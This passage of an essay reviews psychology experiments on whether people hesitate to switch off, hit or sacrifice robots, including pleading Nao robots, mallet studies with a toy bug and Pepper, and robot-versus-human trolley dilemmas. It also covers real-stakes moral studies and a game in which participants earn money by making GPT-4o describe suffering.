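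Because people could give several reasons, the eight who felt pity and the six who respected Nao's will may overlap. Both groups referred to what the robot had said, so between 8 and 13 of the 43 people who heard the plea, roughly a fifth to a third, spared it for a moral reason. That is more than one would expect from the survey ratings, in which people attribute little feeling to existing machines, although nobody had asked these participants beforehand whether switching Nao off would be wrong.

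People may have given these reasons to justify their choice afterward, and the reasons don't show whether anyone believed Nao was afraid. People can pity a film character without believing the character exists, and the person who said "I felt sorry for him based on his statement that he is scared" may have felt the same kind of pity.

All 85 participants also rated how strong their scruples about switching the robot off had been, on a slider from 1 to 101. The average was 39, though ratings again varied very widely, and most people found the decision fairly easy. These ratings include the people whose robot stayed silent, who had little reason for scruples. The paper doesn't report whether people with stronger scruples were more likely to leave Nao on, which would have helped show whether what people said matched what they did.

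### Which part of a plea matters

A robot doesn't seem to need a humanoid body for its protest to have an effect. In *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks*, by Briggs, Gessell and colleagues (2014), participants gave commands to a small robot, which objected to one of the commands. In the initial results, people behaved much the same whether or not the robot looked human, and they did not credit the humanoid with significantly more agency. This left open whether the effect depended on the robot's voice. In a follow-up, *When Robots Object*, Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz found evidence that a protest has to be in words to have an effect, but need not be spoken.

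Sounds of pain, even without words, may be enough to make people reluctant to hurt a robot. Marieke Wieringa, a researcher at Radboud University in the Netherlands, gave people a choice between shaking a robot and doing a boring task. Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy* reports that people were willing to shake a silent robot but chose the boring task once it made pitiful sounds. This is stronger evidence of reluctance than a pause, because people accepted some boredom to spare the robot. According to Radboud University's *Can you feel sorry for a robot*, people also felt guiltier about mistreating a robot that pretended to be distressed, and Wieringa warns that companies could exploit such reactions for profit.

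In a newer experiment, the robot didn't plead. Oberlender and Erel (2025), in *It was Tragic*, had 40 students sort screws while an industrial robot arm leaned over as if watching with interest. A researcher then asked the students to press the power switch so that the arm wouldn't overheat. For half of them, all the motors cut out at once, as they normally do, and the arm collapsed. For the other half, the arm first folded slowly inwards as if falling asleep.

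Of the 20 people who saw the arm collapse, 17 described this in negative terms, mostly about death, such as "dying" or "lifeless". Only 3 of the 20 who saw it fold up did so, and most of the others said it was resting or going to sleep. Oberlender and Erel did not measure hesitation or refusal, so it is unknown whether the students were reluctant. But their descriptions of switching it off depended on how the arm moved after they had pressed the switch. Someone who says a robot died may therefore be describing how its fall looked, and may have had no qualms about switching it off.

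The students also rated the arm that fell asleep as more lifelike than the one that collapsed, even though they described its shutdown less grimly. This fits poorly with the idea that the more alive a robot seems, the more people dislike switching it off.

The talking robots in these experiments spoke scripted lines. A robot running on a language model could respond to a participant's doubts and explain what it was afraid of. That might make its plea more convincing, or less convincing if people assume such a system will say anything.

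### An explicit instruction

Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024), in *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, came closest to repeating the Duisburg-Essen experiment, but they replaced the invitation to switch the robot off with an instruction. At the start, they told 106 Hungarian students to switch Nao off after a task with it. Some students supervised the robot as it crossed a board of picture tiles, some crossed their own board while they and the robot guided each other, and some only described a route to it. When a student was about to switch Nao off, it said "Please, don't turn me off. I'm afraid of the dark."

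At that point 71 students switched it off and 35 (33%) did not. The share was similar in all three groups, so supervising the robot didn't make people significantly more willing to overrule it. Őrsi's doctoral summary, *Certain psychological aspects of human-robot interactions* (2024), combines this result with that of Horstmann and colleagues and concludes that about a third of people will obey such a request regardless of context.

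The 30% and 33% figures count different things, so their similarity means less than it seems to. The 35 students include people who told the experimenter, who was sitting behind a partition in the same room, that they didn't know what to do. The experimenter then assured them that switching Nao off was safe and would not harm it, and according to the published account they all went on to do it. So the students were often asking for advice rather than refusing. Őrsi and colleagues also had no group with a silent robot, although it seems very unlikely that a third of students would have stopped to ask without a plea.

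The iCat, a cat robot, is a counterexample to "regardless of context". It begged too, and all 38 people switched it off. The difference may partly come from how the studies counted hesitation. The iCat's players were alone, and those who were unsure kept talking to the robot until they turned the dial. Bartneck and colleagues recorded them as slow, whereas Őrsi and colleagues would have counted some of them as not switching the robot off.

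The supposed harm to the robot doesn't explain the difference either. The players had read that switching off the iCat would erase its personality forever, which should have made them more reluctant than the participants who met Nao. Bartneck told Popular Science in 2018 that people hesitate "in particular if this means that the robot would lose its memory", but none of these experiments varied what would happen to the robot.

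The students in Hungary took 19.6 seconds on average to decide, with group averages ranging from 8.8 to 45.2 seconds. Unlike Horstmann and colleagues, the researchers also timed students who didn't switch the robot off. These students took longer, especially if they had been supervising the robot, so the timing in Duisburg-Essen may have understated how long the plea delayed people. But some of the Hungarian students probably used that time to work out what the experimenter wanted.

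### Attitudes as predictors

Horstmann and colleagues tested whether people's attitudes to robots were related to how they treated one. They measured negative attitudes with a 14-item scale, on which people rate how far they agree with statements such as "I would feel paranoid talking with a robot." The plea lengthened hesitation only among people with less negative attitudes. The published regression gives an increase of about nine seconds for someone whose score was one standard deviation below the average, and about one second for someone one standard deviation above it. The plea, the attitude score and the combination of the two accounted for 22% of the variation in hesitation.

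A similar pattern appeared for technical affinity, meaning enthusiasm for and trust in technology. The plea slowed enthusiasts and made no clear difference to the others, although the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). Horstmann and colleagues suggest that enthusiasts waited because they were curious about what the robot would say next. If so, the link between attitude and hesitation has little to do with morality. The result also depends heavily on the few people who waited a very long time after the businesslike robot's plea. If several of them happened to like robots, that alone could have produced much of the pattern.

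This study's test of negative attitudes looked only at how long people waited before switching the robot off, and it left out everyone who granted the robot's request. It therefore doesn't show that people with negative attitudes are less inclined to grant such a request, though Őrsi and colleagues cite it as confirming this. Their own experiment is better suited to the question, because the students filled in an attitude questionnaire before they met Nao and the researchers then compared those who switched it off with those who didn't. The two groups did not differ significantly in negative attitudes (p = 0.388).

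The abstract nevertheless reports that positive attitudes made students more likely to leave the robot on. This claim comes from a later analysis, in which a model with all the available predictors did not fit significantly, so the researchers tried smaller versions and kept the best one. In that model, each additional point of negative attitude, on a scale from −3 to +3, multiplied the odds of switching Nao off by 1.67 (p = 0.033). When researchers choose a model because it fits, its significant results are more likely to be flukes. But the attitude scale was also not very reliable in this sample, which can hide a real relationship. The experiment therefore does not settle whether attitudes predict who will spare a robot.

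The same model included the students' later reports of how tense the request had made them feel. Students who reported more tension were more likely to leave the robot on. The tension may have led them to spare Nao, or they may have felt tense because they had just ignored an instruction.

According to Őrsi and colleagues' summary of a 2019 experiment by Spatola, people who thought of mind and body as separate had more negative attitudes to robots and were more likely to switch off a robot that protested. Spatola didn't report how many people switched it off, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

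Attitude scales like these mainly measure whether people find robots unsettling, interesting or useful. Someone may feel uneasy around robots and still think it cruel to switch off one that is afraid, and an enthusiast may see a pleading Nao as an amusing piece of programming. Neither questionnaire included a question about whether switching the robot off was wrong, so a weak link between such scales and conduct is little evidence about whether stated moral concern would predict conduct.

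## Told to hit a humanoid robot, then asked why

Researchers who time how long people take to harm a robot often interpret a long delay as concern for the robot. In one experiment with a mallet, people who were more compassionate in general waited longer before hitting a small toy robot. But in another mallet experiment, the experimenter asked people what they had been thinking, and many of their answers had nothing to do with the robot's welfare.

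### A robot bug called Frank

Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015), in *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*, asked 101 people to watch a Hexbug Nano, a small toy that looks and moves like an insect. The toy moved around a small enclosure for some participants and lay still for others. The experimenter then put it on a board where a hidden magnet held it in place, handed the participant a mallet and told them to hit it. Participants had not known they would be told to do this, though the researchers had reminded them that they could stop at any time.

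About two thirds of them had first read a short text about the robot. One version introduced it as Frank, who was friendly, easily distracted and fond of the colour red. The other called it "this object", but said it had got out of the building the week before and had behaved oddly ever since.

People hesitated for an average of 5.4 seconds after reading the story about Frank, 6.1 seconds after the story without a name, and 3.5 seconds after reading nothing. Hesitation times did not differ significantly between the two stories. Each story differed significantly from no story, but with p-values only slightly under 0.05, and only because the researchers used one-sided tests, which count a difference only in the direction they had predicted. Two-sided tests would have given p-values of about 0.09.

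The effect was much clearer when the robot lay still. People who had read a story then hesitated for 6.5 seconds on average, and the others for 2.6 (p < 0.004). When the robot moved, the averages were 5.1 and 4.4 seconds, a difference that could easily be chance. Darling and colleagues had expected people to hesitate longer when the robot moved, but overall movement made no difference. They suggest that some participants disliked insects, since a few mentioned cockroaches or bugs afterwards, or that the toy's simple movements disappointed people who had just read about its adventures.

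After the task, participants filled in three scales from a standard empathy questionnaire. One measures empathic concern, a tendency to feel compassion for others. People who scored in the upper half on this scale had waited 6.4 seconds on average, and those in the lower half 3.6 (p < 0.005). The other two scales measure how readily someone identifies with fictional characters and how distressed they become at other people's misfortunes. Neither made a significant difference to how long people waited.

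Darling and colleagues conclude from this result that empathy was at least part of the reason people hesitated. A story might make a robot seem more sophisticated and therefore more valuable, but they argue that reluctance to break something valuable wouldn't explain why compassionate people in particular hesitated longer. Some participants also described feeling empathy. One wrote, "I had sympathy with him after reading his profile".

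This is probably the best evidence that hesitation is related to empathy, but it doesn't show whom the empathy was for. A compassionate person might also worry about the people in the laboratory, who had apparently grown fond enough of the toy to name it. Another weakness is that participants answered the questionnaire after hitting the robot. Darling and colleagues assumed that this would not affect the scores, because the questionnaire measures a lasting trait, but someone who has just struggled to hit a toy might well describe themselves as more soft-hearted.

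The researchers also found that the link between empathic concern and hesitation depended on whether people had read a story. The correlation was 0.37 among those who had and −0.12 among those who hadn't. The interaction was statistically significant (p < 0.044), but this analysis covered only the robot that lay still, which the researchers chose because the stories had made the most difference there. It included only about 17 people who had not read a story.

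In *Can We Learn About Empathy From Torturing Robots?*, an interview with Lalji (2015), Kate Darling put the finding more strongly. She said that people with high empathy "didn't much care about the object when it was just an object", but that calling it Frank and giving it a backstory had a huge effect on them. The correlation of 0.37 is moderate and accounts for roughly 14% of the variation in how people ranked on hesitation. The analysis also combined the two stories, so it can't show that the name mattered.

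### Ten minutes with Pepper

Darling and colleagues asked participants why they had hesitated, but only in a short written survey. Katie Riddoch and Emily Cross, of the University of Glasgow, focused on this question in *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet* (2021). Their interviews came from an experiment on whether people grow fonder of a robot whose lights flash in time with their own heartbeat. The lights made no difference to how much people liked the robot or how long they hesitated, so Riddoch and Cross analysed all the interviews together. They had usable recordings from 65 people aged 18 to 83, none of whom had met the robot before.

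The robot was Pepper, a humanoid 1.2 metres tall with large eyes. Participants spent five minutes drawing it and making notes on its appearance. They then watched it do tai chi, pretend to vacuum and play an imaginary saxophone. In the last three minutes, Pepper helped them write a shopping list by asking questions such as whether they preferred tea or coffee. A hidden experimenter triggered each line, including replies such as "Ooh, tea. I will add that to the list." Riddoch and Cross avoided lines in which Pepper described itself or its tastes, because they didn't want to suggest that it was alive, but they overlooked a comment in an introductory video that Pepper was four years old.

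After a computer task, participants sat down in front of Pepper again and put on safety goggles. The experimenter told them that this Pepper was one of ten "totally shatterproof" robots, which would break safely and be easy to repair. She said the laboratory wanted to know what happens when someone has to hit a robot, for example to disable one that has malfunctioned. She then handed them a metal mallet and asked for "one hard hit on the head". If they objected, she answered, "It's just part of the experiment." After a third objection, she ended the task and counted it as a refusal.

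Nobody hit Pepper, which was too expensive to break. As soon as a participant stood up to do it, the experimenter asked for the mallet back and explained that the participant would not be hitting the robot. Hesitation time therefore ran from the end of the instruction to the moment the participant began to stand.

Of the 65 people, 62 stood up and three refused. Forty-four stood up without protest, and most people hesitated for less than 25 seconds. But in the interviews, 37 people said they had not wanted to hit Pepper and had agreed because they thought it was an essential part of the experiment. If all these counts refer to the same 65 people, only 18 of those who stood up had protested first, so at least 19 of the 37 stood up without protesting. Twenty-four people described an inner conflict, in which they knew that Pepper was a machine and still felt upset or anxious about hitting it.

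Standing up meant different things to different people. Twenty people spoke of giving the robot only a light tap, so some of those who agreed planned to disobey the instruction to hit it hard. Five were excited by the chance to smash something supposedly unbreakable, and one of them wanted "to be the first to properly break it". Seven said they had thought or felt nothing.

Thirty-three people described Pepper as more than an object, for example by giving it a gender, sensing someone there, or crediting it with emotions or pain. This count groups people who thought Pepper might be hurt with people who may only have called it "he", so it doesn't measure how many thought Pepper was sentient. Sixteen people said they felt a connection to Pepper, which they described as friendship, protectiveness, or something like their bond with their car. So at least 17 of the 33 didn't say they felt connected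 to it. Nine of the 16 mentioned the conversation about shopping, even though Pepper had only offered a choice between two answers and repeated the one they gave.

Riddoch and Cross also compared the ten people who reported the closest bonds, such as friendship or attachment, with the other 55. The two groups didn't differ significantly in empathy, negative attitudes to robots, or general tendency to anthropomorphize. This doesn't contradict Darling's result, because feeling a bond is different from hesitating. Also, with only ten people in one group, the comparison could detect only large differences.

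### Reasons that had nothing to do with Pepper's welfare

Many of the reasons participants gave would have applied equally to expensive equipment with no face. The table shows how many people mentioned each of the main reasons. Each person could give more than one.

| What participants mentioned | People (of 65) |
|---|---|
| Taking in the instruction and the sudden change of task | 30 |
| Dislike of destroying property in general | 30 |
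| The cost of the robot | 25 |
| Waste | 19 |
| Surprise at the mallet, especially its weight | 18 |
| Worry about how the robot might react | 13 |
| Planning how to do the most damage | 7 |
| Suspicion that the instruction was a joke | 6 |

Thirty people needed time to take in the instruction, having just finished a repetitive computer task. Thirteen people said they were confused about what the experimenter expected. Three remembered Milgram's experiment and wondered whether this was another test of obedience. Four of those surprised by the mallet had assumed it was plastic or fake until they picked it up.

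Nobody had told participants what Pepper cost, but they guessed that it was expensive from its size, fine movements and seemingly intelligent answers. Three weren't sure whether they would have to pay for repairs. All 25 people who mentioned the cost still agreed to hit the robot, and none of them raised the cost with the experimenter, so an observer timing them would have seen only a pause.

The objection to destroying property went beyond its cost. One participant said they would feel the same about smashing a toaster, because of the work its designers had put into it. This is a kind of moral objection, but it concerns the designers rather than the robot. For others, concern about property clearly did not fully explain their reluctance. One was puzzled by how difficult they had found the task, and asked why hitting Pepper should be any different from smashing a computer.

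Worry about the robot's reaction could be either selfish or kind. One participant was afraid that Pepper would hit back. Another hoped that it was switched off, because otherwise it could "probably feel pain". The seven people who were working out how to do the most damage may have hesitated because they were keen to hit the robot well, so a pause is not necessarily a sign of sympathy.

### How much a pause can reveal

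IEEE Spectrum's *Good news humans have trouble killing robots* repeated the iCat researchers' inference that people who hesitate to switch off a robot see it as partly alive. *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* similarly cites Darling's result to support the idea that robots which provoke an emotional response are more likely to receive moral consideration. But someone may hesitate because a robot looks expensive, without believing that it is alive or caring what happens to it.

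The Glasgow interviews cast the most doubt on hesitation time when a researcher treats one group's average pause as a measure of its empathy. Comparing two randomly assigned groups is safer, because reasons for hesitating that apply equally to both tend to cancel out. All of Darling's participants received the same kind of mallet and the same toy, so surprise at the mallet is unlikely to explain why those who had read a story took longer. Surprise would still make the times more variable, making a real difference harder to detect in a small sample.

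A reason for holding back doesn't cancel out between groups if the experimenter's change also affects it. The qualities that made Pepper seem like a companion also made it look expensive, so a researcher who gives one group a more intelligent robot is probably also giving them one that looks more expensive. Darling's toy was cheap, so cost is a less likely explanation, but her stories may have made the order more confusing. Someone who has just read that Frank likes to play may need a moment to understand the instruction to hit him with a mallet. The sudden plea from Horstmann's businesslike robot may also have confused people, although they worry less about damaging property when switching a robot off.

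Riddoch and Cross found in their interviews that people hesitated for many reasons, but do not report how long people with each reason waited. Concern for the robot could therefore account for a large part of the longest pauses, or for very little of them.

A short pause is ambiguous too. Four people said everything happened so quickly that they followed the instruction without thinking. Someone might stand up at once and only then realise they don't want to hit the robot. The clock would already have stopped, so they would look as unconcerned as someone who felt nothing.

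Researchers could separate these causes by asking some participants to hit an equally expensive machine that nobody would think of as a companion. If they took just as long, concern for Pepper would be a poor explanation of the delay. Researchers could also measure reluctance without timing people. In Wieringa's Dutch experiment, according to Radboud University, participants could shorten a boring task by shaking a robot for longer, so the amount of boredom they accepted showed how reluctant they were. The time people need to understand the instruction matters less when nobody is timing their response. The robot's cost should also matter less if the silent robot and the one that made pitiful sounds looked equally valuable, although some people may have taken the sounds as a sign that the robot was about to break.

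### Whether to believe the explanations

The Glasgow participants were interviewed after they had agreed to hit the robot with a mallet, so they had a reason to say that they never wanted to. Thirteen said they felt tricked, and some called themselves gullible or stupid. Saying that the experiment required them to hit the robot was a respectable excuse, especially because the interviewer was the experimenter who had given the instruction. The figure of 37 reluctant participants may therefore be too high.

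Some of the reluctance was visible before the interviews began, though. When the experimenter told people that they would not have to hit Pepper, many exhaled loudly, slumped on the desk or said something like "thank goodness". These reactions are harder to dismiss as excuses, because people had them before anyone asked for an explanation. In the interviews, 31 people said they had felt relieved. The relief supports the claim that people were reluctant, but it doesn't show that Pepper was the reason. As Riddoch and Cross point out, people could be relieved for several reasons, such as avoiding a repair bill or not having to act against their principles.

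Embarrassment could distort the answers in the other direction. One participant said that it "sounds ridiculous" before explaining that they had put themselves in the robot's shoes. Others may have felt sorry for the robot too but mentioned its price because that sounded more sensible. If so, more than 16 people felt a connection to Pepper, and fewer than 25 were mainly worried about the cost.

Riddoch and Cross considered this possibility for the people who said they had felt nothing, and believed them, partly because neither the conversations nor the questionnaires had revealed any obvious bias against robots. That makes it less likely that these people were belittling the robot because they disliked robots, but someone without that bias could still be embarrassed to admit being fond of one.

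To avoid influencing the answers, the interviewer called Pepper "the robot" and asked open questions, such as what had been going through the participant's mind. Still, asking people whether they felt any emotions may prompt them to look for some. The counts also depend heavily on one researcher's judgement of which remarks belonged together. A second person categorised only about a tenth of the transcripts, and illness prevented the two from discussing their differences as planned.

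These problems affect some answers more than others. People gain little by pretending that a mallet surprised them or that an instruction confused them, so there is no particular reason to doubt those answers, and they are enough to show that a pause can have causes other than empathy. The number of people who felt reluctant or attached is less certain, because justification and embarrassment could both have changed their answers.

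Even if every answer was sincere, people can be reluctant to hit a robot without thinking it wrong. Nobody asked participants before the task whether hitting Pepper would be wrong, so the study cannot show whether those who thought so were slower to stand up or more likely to refuse. One participant said they would have refused if the experimenter had handed them the mallet at home and pointed to her own robot, because there would have been no reason to hit it. The participant was describing a hypothetical choice to someone who had just watched them stand up to hit Pepper.

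## Choosing between a robot and human lives

People who refused to hit Pepper risked, at worst, annoying an experimenter. Some researchers have asked what people would do if sparing a robot meant letting humans die. They base their questions on the trolley problem, a thought experiment that the philosopher Philippa Foot proposed in 1967. In it, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and someone standing by a lever can divert it onto a track where it will kill only one. Most people say they would pull the lever.

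### One robot against a group of injured people

In *Saving the robot or the human?*, Nijssen, Müller and colleagues (2019) asked people whether they would sacrifice one individual to save a group of injured humans. The individual was a human, a humanlike robot or a plainly mechanical robot. A short story introduced the individual either neutrally or as having human attributes.

*Caring About Robots* (2019), a blog post about the paper's two experiments, reports that people sacrificed robots more readily than humans. They were less willing to sacrifice a robot if it looked human or if the story had given it human attributes. Those attributes included both thoughts and feelings, so the second experiment separated them. Some people read about a robot that acted on its own initiative, and others read about one that had feelings. People were less willing to sacrifice the robot with feelings than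 the one with initiative.

This agrees with the survey by Ladak and colleagues, in which perceived feeling also mattered more than perceived agency. It also makes sense if people take the stories at face value, since a robot that can plan but can't suffer loses less by being crushed. But survey respondents mostly deny that real machines have the feelings described in the stories, so the result may not apply to existing robots.

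### What the headlines got wrong

Radboud University's press release, *What is the value of a robot life?* (2019), begins "People are prepared to save a robot at the cost of human lives" and adds that this happens under certain conditions. The Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich (LMU), where one of the researchers worked, gave its release a blunter headline, *Robot saved, people take the hit*. Both releases make it sound as if people typically picked the robot.

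People were less likely to sacrifice a robot with feelings than one without them. That would be true even if the share who sacrificed it fell only from 95% to 80% (invented figures), which would mean four in five people still saved the humans. Radboud's release gives no percentages, so its readers can't tell whether a handful of people or a majority spared the robot. *Caring About Robots* is more careful and says only that some participants would not sacrifice a robot.

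Even those who spared the robot may not have valued it above the injured people. Many people refuse to sacrifice one human to save five, but this doesn't mean they think one life is worth more than five. They may object to killing someone as a means of rescue, or not want to be the one who decides. If people come to believe from a story that a robot can suffer, some of them may feel the same reluctance to sacrifice it. To show that people value a robot above humans, a researcher would have to ask which they would rescue from a fire, where they wouldn't be actively harming the one they left behind.

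### Whether people believe the story

Telling people that a robot has feelings doesn't guarantee that they accept it. In *Anti-Robot Speciesism*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025) studied attitudes toward robots described as indistinguishable from humans. In one experiment, each participant saw a photograph of a person and was told that it showed either a human or an advanced humanoid robot. Those who were told it was a robot expected to feel less comfortable with it than those who were told it was a human. In interviews, most people preferred humans even after the researchers assured them that the robots would be identical in every way. Many eventually said that the robots were not alive, or lacked a soul or consciousness.

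The last of these six experiments comes close to a sacrifice dilemma, though none of them was one. When De Freitas and colleagues presented the robots as workers in hazardous environments, people thought the robots were less able to understand that they were being harmed, and felt less moral concern for them. The researchers compare this to the way people play down the minds of animals they eat. If they are right, presenting a robot as the thing to sacrifice may itself lead people to attribute less feeling to it. Nijssen's stories may then have changed people's beliefs less than the wording suggests, because this tendency would have counteracted their effect.

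Age may also affect how much moral standing people grant robots. In *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots*, Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom compared how 415 children and 156 adults regarded a human boy and a humanoid robot. Children generally granted the robot moral standing, but as they got older they granted it less and tended to deny that it could feel. This again suggests that a robot's perceived moral standing depends on whether people think it can feel, though beliefs about robots could change with age for many reasons.

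### Money against another person's pain

Nijssen's participants responded to hypothetical dilemmas. No ethics board would approve a version with real lives at stake, but researchers have compared imagined and real choices in milder dilemmas that didn't involve robots.

FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, gave 20 people in Cambridge a £20 note each. Each participant first met a confederate posing as a second volunteer and felt a mild sample shock. In each of 20 rounds, the participant could then spend up to £1 to weaken the shock the other person was about to get, and a full £1 cancelled it. After each choice, participants watched what they believed was live video of the other person's hand, but the researchers had filmed the shocks earlier, using real ones. At the end, a random draw could multiply the participant's remaining money by up to ten.

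A separate group of 26 people read a short description of the same situation. They said they would keep £1.53 on average, and 7% said they would keep anything. In the real version, people kept £12.52 on average, and all of them kept something. The researchers also surveyed 88 other people, and 74% expected the opposite, that participants would inflict less harm when the money and shocks were real.

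The two versions are harder to compare than they seem, because the written one asked only whether people would spend all of their £20 to stop the shocks or keep all of it. The published average and spread are almost exactly what one would get if two people kept the full £20 and the other 24 kept nothing. Someone who would really have paid 80p a round could not say so. The real version allowed such compromises, and that alone makes it more likely that everyone keeps something.

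In a second experiment, FeldmanHall and colleagues tried three more imaginary versions, each closer to the real one. In the closest, 15 people met the other volunteer, felt the sample shock and went through all 20 rounds, but knew that the money and the later shocks were imaginary. They kept about as much money as people in the real version (p = 0.91 for the difference). So people could imagine the choice quite accurately once they were in the laboratory and deciding round by round. The short written description had given the participants, or the researchers, the wrong idea of what people would do.

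More detailed scenarios don't always predict real judgments better, though. In *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, people judged whether someone should press a button in a small game show. When the researchers staged the show, more people thought a player should press it than thought an audience member should. The pattern was reversed among people who only imagined the show, and the far-fetched train dilemma better predicted judgments about the real one.

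FeldmanHall's study shows that choices differed on average between the real and imagined versions. It can't show that people's imagined choices fail to predict their real ones, because different people took part in each version. Those who would have given the most generous answers on paper may also have kept the least money.

### One mouse or five

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, gave the same people imaginary dilemmas and then one presented as real. Students at Ghent University read ten imaginary dilemmas of the trolley type and rated from 1 to 5 how morally appropriate it was to harm one to save more. A week or two later, 192 of them came to a laboratory one at a time and saw two cages wired to a shock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The experimenter said that in 20 seconds the five mice would get a very painful but nonlethal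 shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. The machine never delivered a shock.

In the laboratory, 16% of the students let the timer run out without pressing the button. Of another 83 students who read a description of the same situation, 34% said they would not press it (p = 0.017 for the difference). Bostyn and colleagues suggest that people may misjudge a situation they have never been in, or that the wish to look virtuous may influence hypothetical answers more than real choices.

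The students' ratings of the ten dilemmas didn't significantly predict what they did with the mice. Each extra point in favour of harming one to save more multiplied the odds of pressing the button by 1.35 (p = 0.406). Among the students who only imagined the mice, the multiplier was 2.14 (p = 0.030). This difference doesn't establish that moral opinions predict other opinions but not acts, because the published figures imply that the true multiplier for the real mice could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 2.7, a range that includes 2.14. Only about 31 students refrained from pressing, so there was little variation in behaviour to predict.

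Plunkett and Greene (2019) agreed that studying imagined choices can't replace studying real ones but disputed how Bostyn and colleagues interpreted the data. In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford objected instead that the laboratory version measured what people chose, not what they judged to be right. The ten dilemmas measured what people judged to be morally appropriate. A student might think it appropriate to press the button and still not bring themselves to do it, in which case even a perfect measure of moral opinion would predict conduct poorly.

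The students also had doubts about the set-up. They said afterwards that they had been 55% sure, on average, that no shock would come, so the typical student thought the shock was about as likely to be fake as real. Only 12 said they had been certain, and leaving them out didn't change the results. Most students still felt uncomfortable, rating their discomfort at an average of 5.3 out of 7.

The students' earlier answers did help predict this discomfort. Those who had approved of harming one to save more felt less uncomfortable, had fewer doubts and pressed the button sooner. Students with more empathy for animals felt more uncomfortable, but they were no more or less likely to press it. Mice would suffer whichever option a student picked, so caring about mice gave no obvious reason to leave the button alone. This last result therefore doesn't show that concern has no effect on conduct.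 In Nijssen's dilemma, by contrast, concern for the robot favours only one of the options.

### The same dilemma with people

A larger experiment has since revised the result with the mice. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, 794 people chose whether to let two volunteers receive a painful shock or direct it to a third. The shocks were real this time. Bostyn writes in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality* that participants had to approach the third person, make eye contact and push a button on that person's shoulder to redirect the current. The participants had answered a set of imaginary dilemmas two weeks before.

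Their answers did predict their choices, but only weakly. The paper's abstract calls the prediction moderate, while Bostyn's essay calls the connection "only very modest". A link this weak could easily have gone undetected among the 192 students in the mouse study, so the two studies don't really conflict.

Participants faced the same choice again after watching the volunteers receive the first shock. About a third of them switched, mostly to share out the pain. Others gave reasons that trolley problems usually leave out. One thought the pair were better off because they had each other, and another didn't want to overrule the fate that had decided who sat where. If people reverse their decision within one session because of what has just happened, a single answer about a robot is unlikely to reflect a fixed ranking of robots and humans.

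### What carries over to robots

In both FeldmanHall's study and the one with the mice, people were more willing to hurt a particular victim in the laboratory than in a hypothetical scenario. If robots follow the same pattern, people would sacrifice them even more readily than they said they would in Nijssen's study, and the headlines would be even less accurate.

The pattern may not transfer to robots. Greed explains much of what happened in Cambridge, and nobody in Nijssen's dilemma gains anything by sacrificing the robot, though some researchers have since introduced self-interest by offering people real money to harm an AI. A real robot could also talk, unlike the mice, and Horstmann's experiment suggests that a spoken plea persuades some people to leave on a robot they would otherwise have switched off without much thought. That would make people gentler toward a real robot than their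 answers to a hypothetical dilemma suggest. But her participants lost nothing by leaving the robot on, and a plea might have very little effect when an injured person is also calling for help.

So the direction of the error is unknown. A researcher could find out more by adapting the Ghent design. Participants would first answer Nijssen's dilemma, and some weeks later choose between letting a volunteer receive a mild shock and destroying a robot that had just been talking to them. The stakes would be small, but the volunteer's pain and the damage to the robot would be real, and the researcher could compare each person's two answers.

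### Whether sparing the robot would be wrong

In *Whether to Save a Robot or a Human*, Mamak (2021), a criminal law scholar, calls Nijssen's results alarming. His argument is mainly legal. Current legal systems value human life above everything else they protect and can require people to save it, while they treat a robot as somebody's property. A person who lets a human die or come to harm to spare a robot may therefore be committing a crime, even if they sincerely believe the robot feels pain.

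His moral argument is more conditional, because it depends on why a robot would matter. If moral standing comes from a capacity such as sentience or intelligence, humans take priority as long as robots have less of it. Mamak thinks that always preferring the human could be discrimination if a robot had as much of that capacity as a human, and he doesn't rule out putting the robot first if it had more. On a view that goes back to Kant, people should avoid cruelty to animals because it hardens them towards other people. By the same reasoning, robots would have no moral claim of their own, so the human would always take priority. Others think that a robot's standing depends on its relationships with people, and Mamak finds no clear answer in that view.

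One reply is that Nijssen's participants were responding to a thought experiment, not proposing rules for ambulance crews. The ones who hesitated most had read that the robot was conscious and could suffer, which is close to the case where Mamak finds the ethics unsettled. It would be odd to blame them for taking the story seriously. Affection for a real robot doesn't have to stop people from risking it either. Soldiers have held funerals for mine-clearing robots, a practice that helped prompt Nijssen's research, but armies sent those robots into danger anyway.

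This reply is effective against the claim that people would choose robots over humans, but less effective against the narrower worry that they would take too long to decide. According to Radboud's release, people found the dilemma harder the more human the robot seemed, and Mamak points out that a driver in an accident has only seconds to decide. Someone who would certainly save the human in the end could still lose those seconds. It is hard to say whether they would, because researchers have measured hesitation times only in laboratories where nobody's life was in danger and participants had no reason to hurry.

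Mamak suggests that the law might require manufacturers to mark robots so that people can tell them from humans in an emergency. A mark would help a driver who wants to save the human but can't tell which of two figures in the road is the robot, though it would do little to change the mind of someone who thinks robots deserve rescue.

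## Harming a chatbot for money

People usually lose nothing by leaving a pleading robot switched on. But in Carter Allen and Lucius Caviola's AI Harm Game, described in *Moral Concern for AI*, participants could earn extra money by making a chatbot describe its own suffering. They turned the money down about half the time.

### The AI Harm Game

The 498 participants, all from the United States, played three rounds with GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI. In each round they chose between harming the AI for a small bonus and leaving it alone. The AI vividly described its suffering if they harmed it and thanked them if they didn't. On average, participants harmed it in 1.4 of the three rounds (47%) and became less willing to do so as the game went on.

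Caviola reports a higher figure from an earlier version of the study, titled *Reluctance to Harm AI*, which used GPT-4 with added instructions to behave as if it could feel. The chatbot described its pain at length and begged participants to stop when they harmed it, and expressed gratitude or relief in similar detail when they held back. People harmed it in about 1.8 of the three rounds (60%), compared with 1.4 in the current version. These participants also rated its capacity to suffer from 0 (none) to 100 (comparable to a human), and the average rose from 9.5 before the game to 15.1 afterwards. Participants in the current version were also generally sceptical that AI can suffer.

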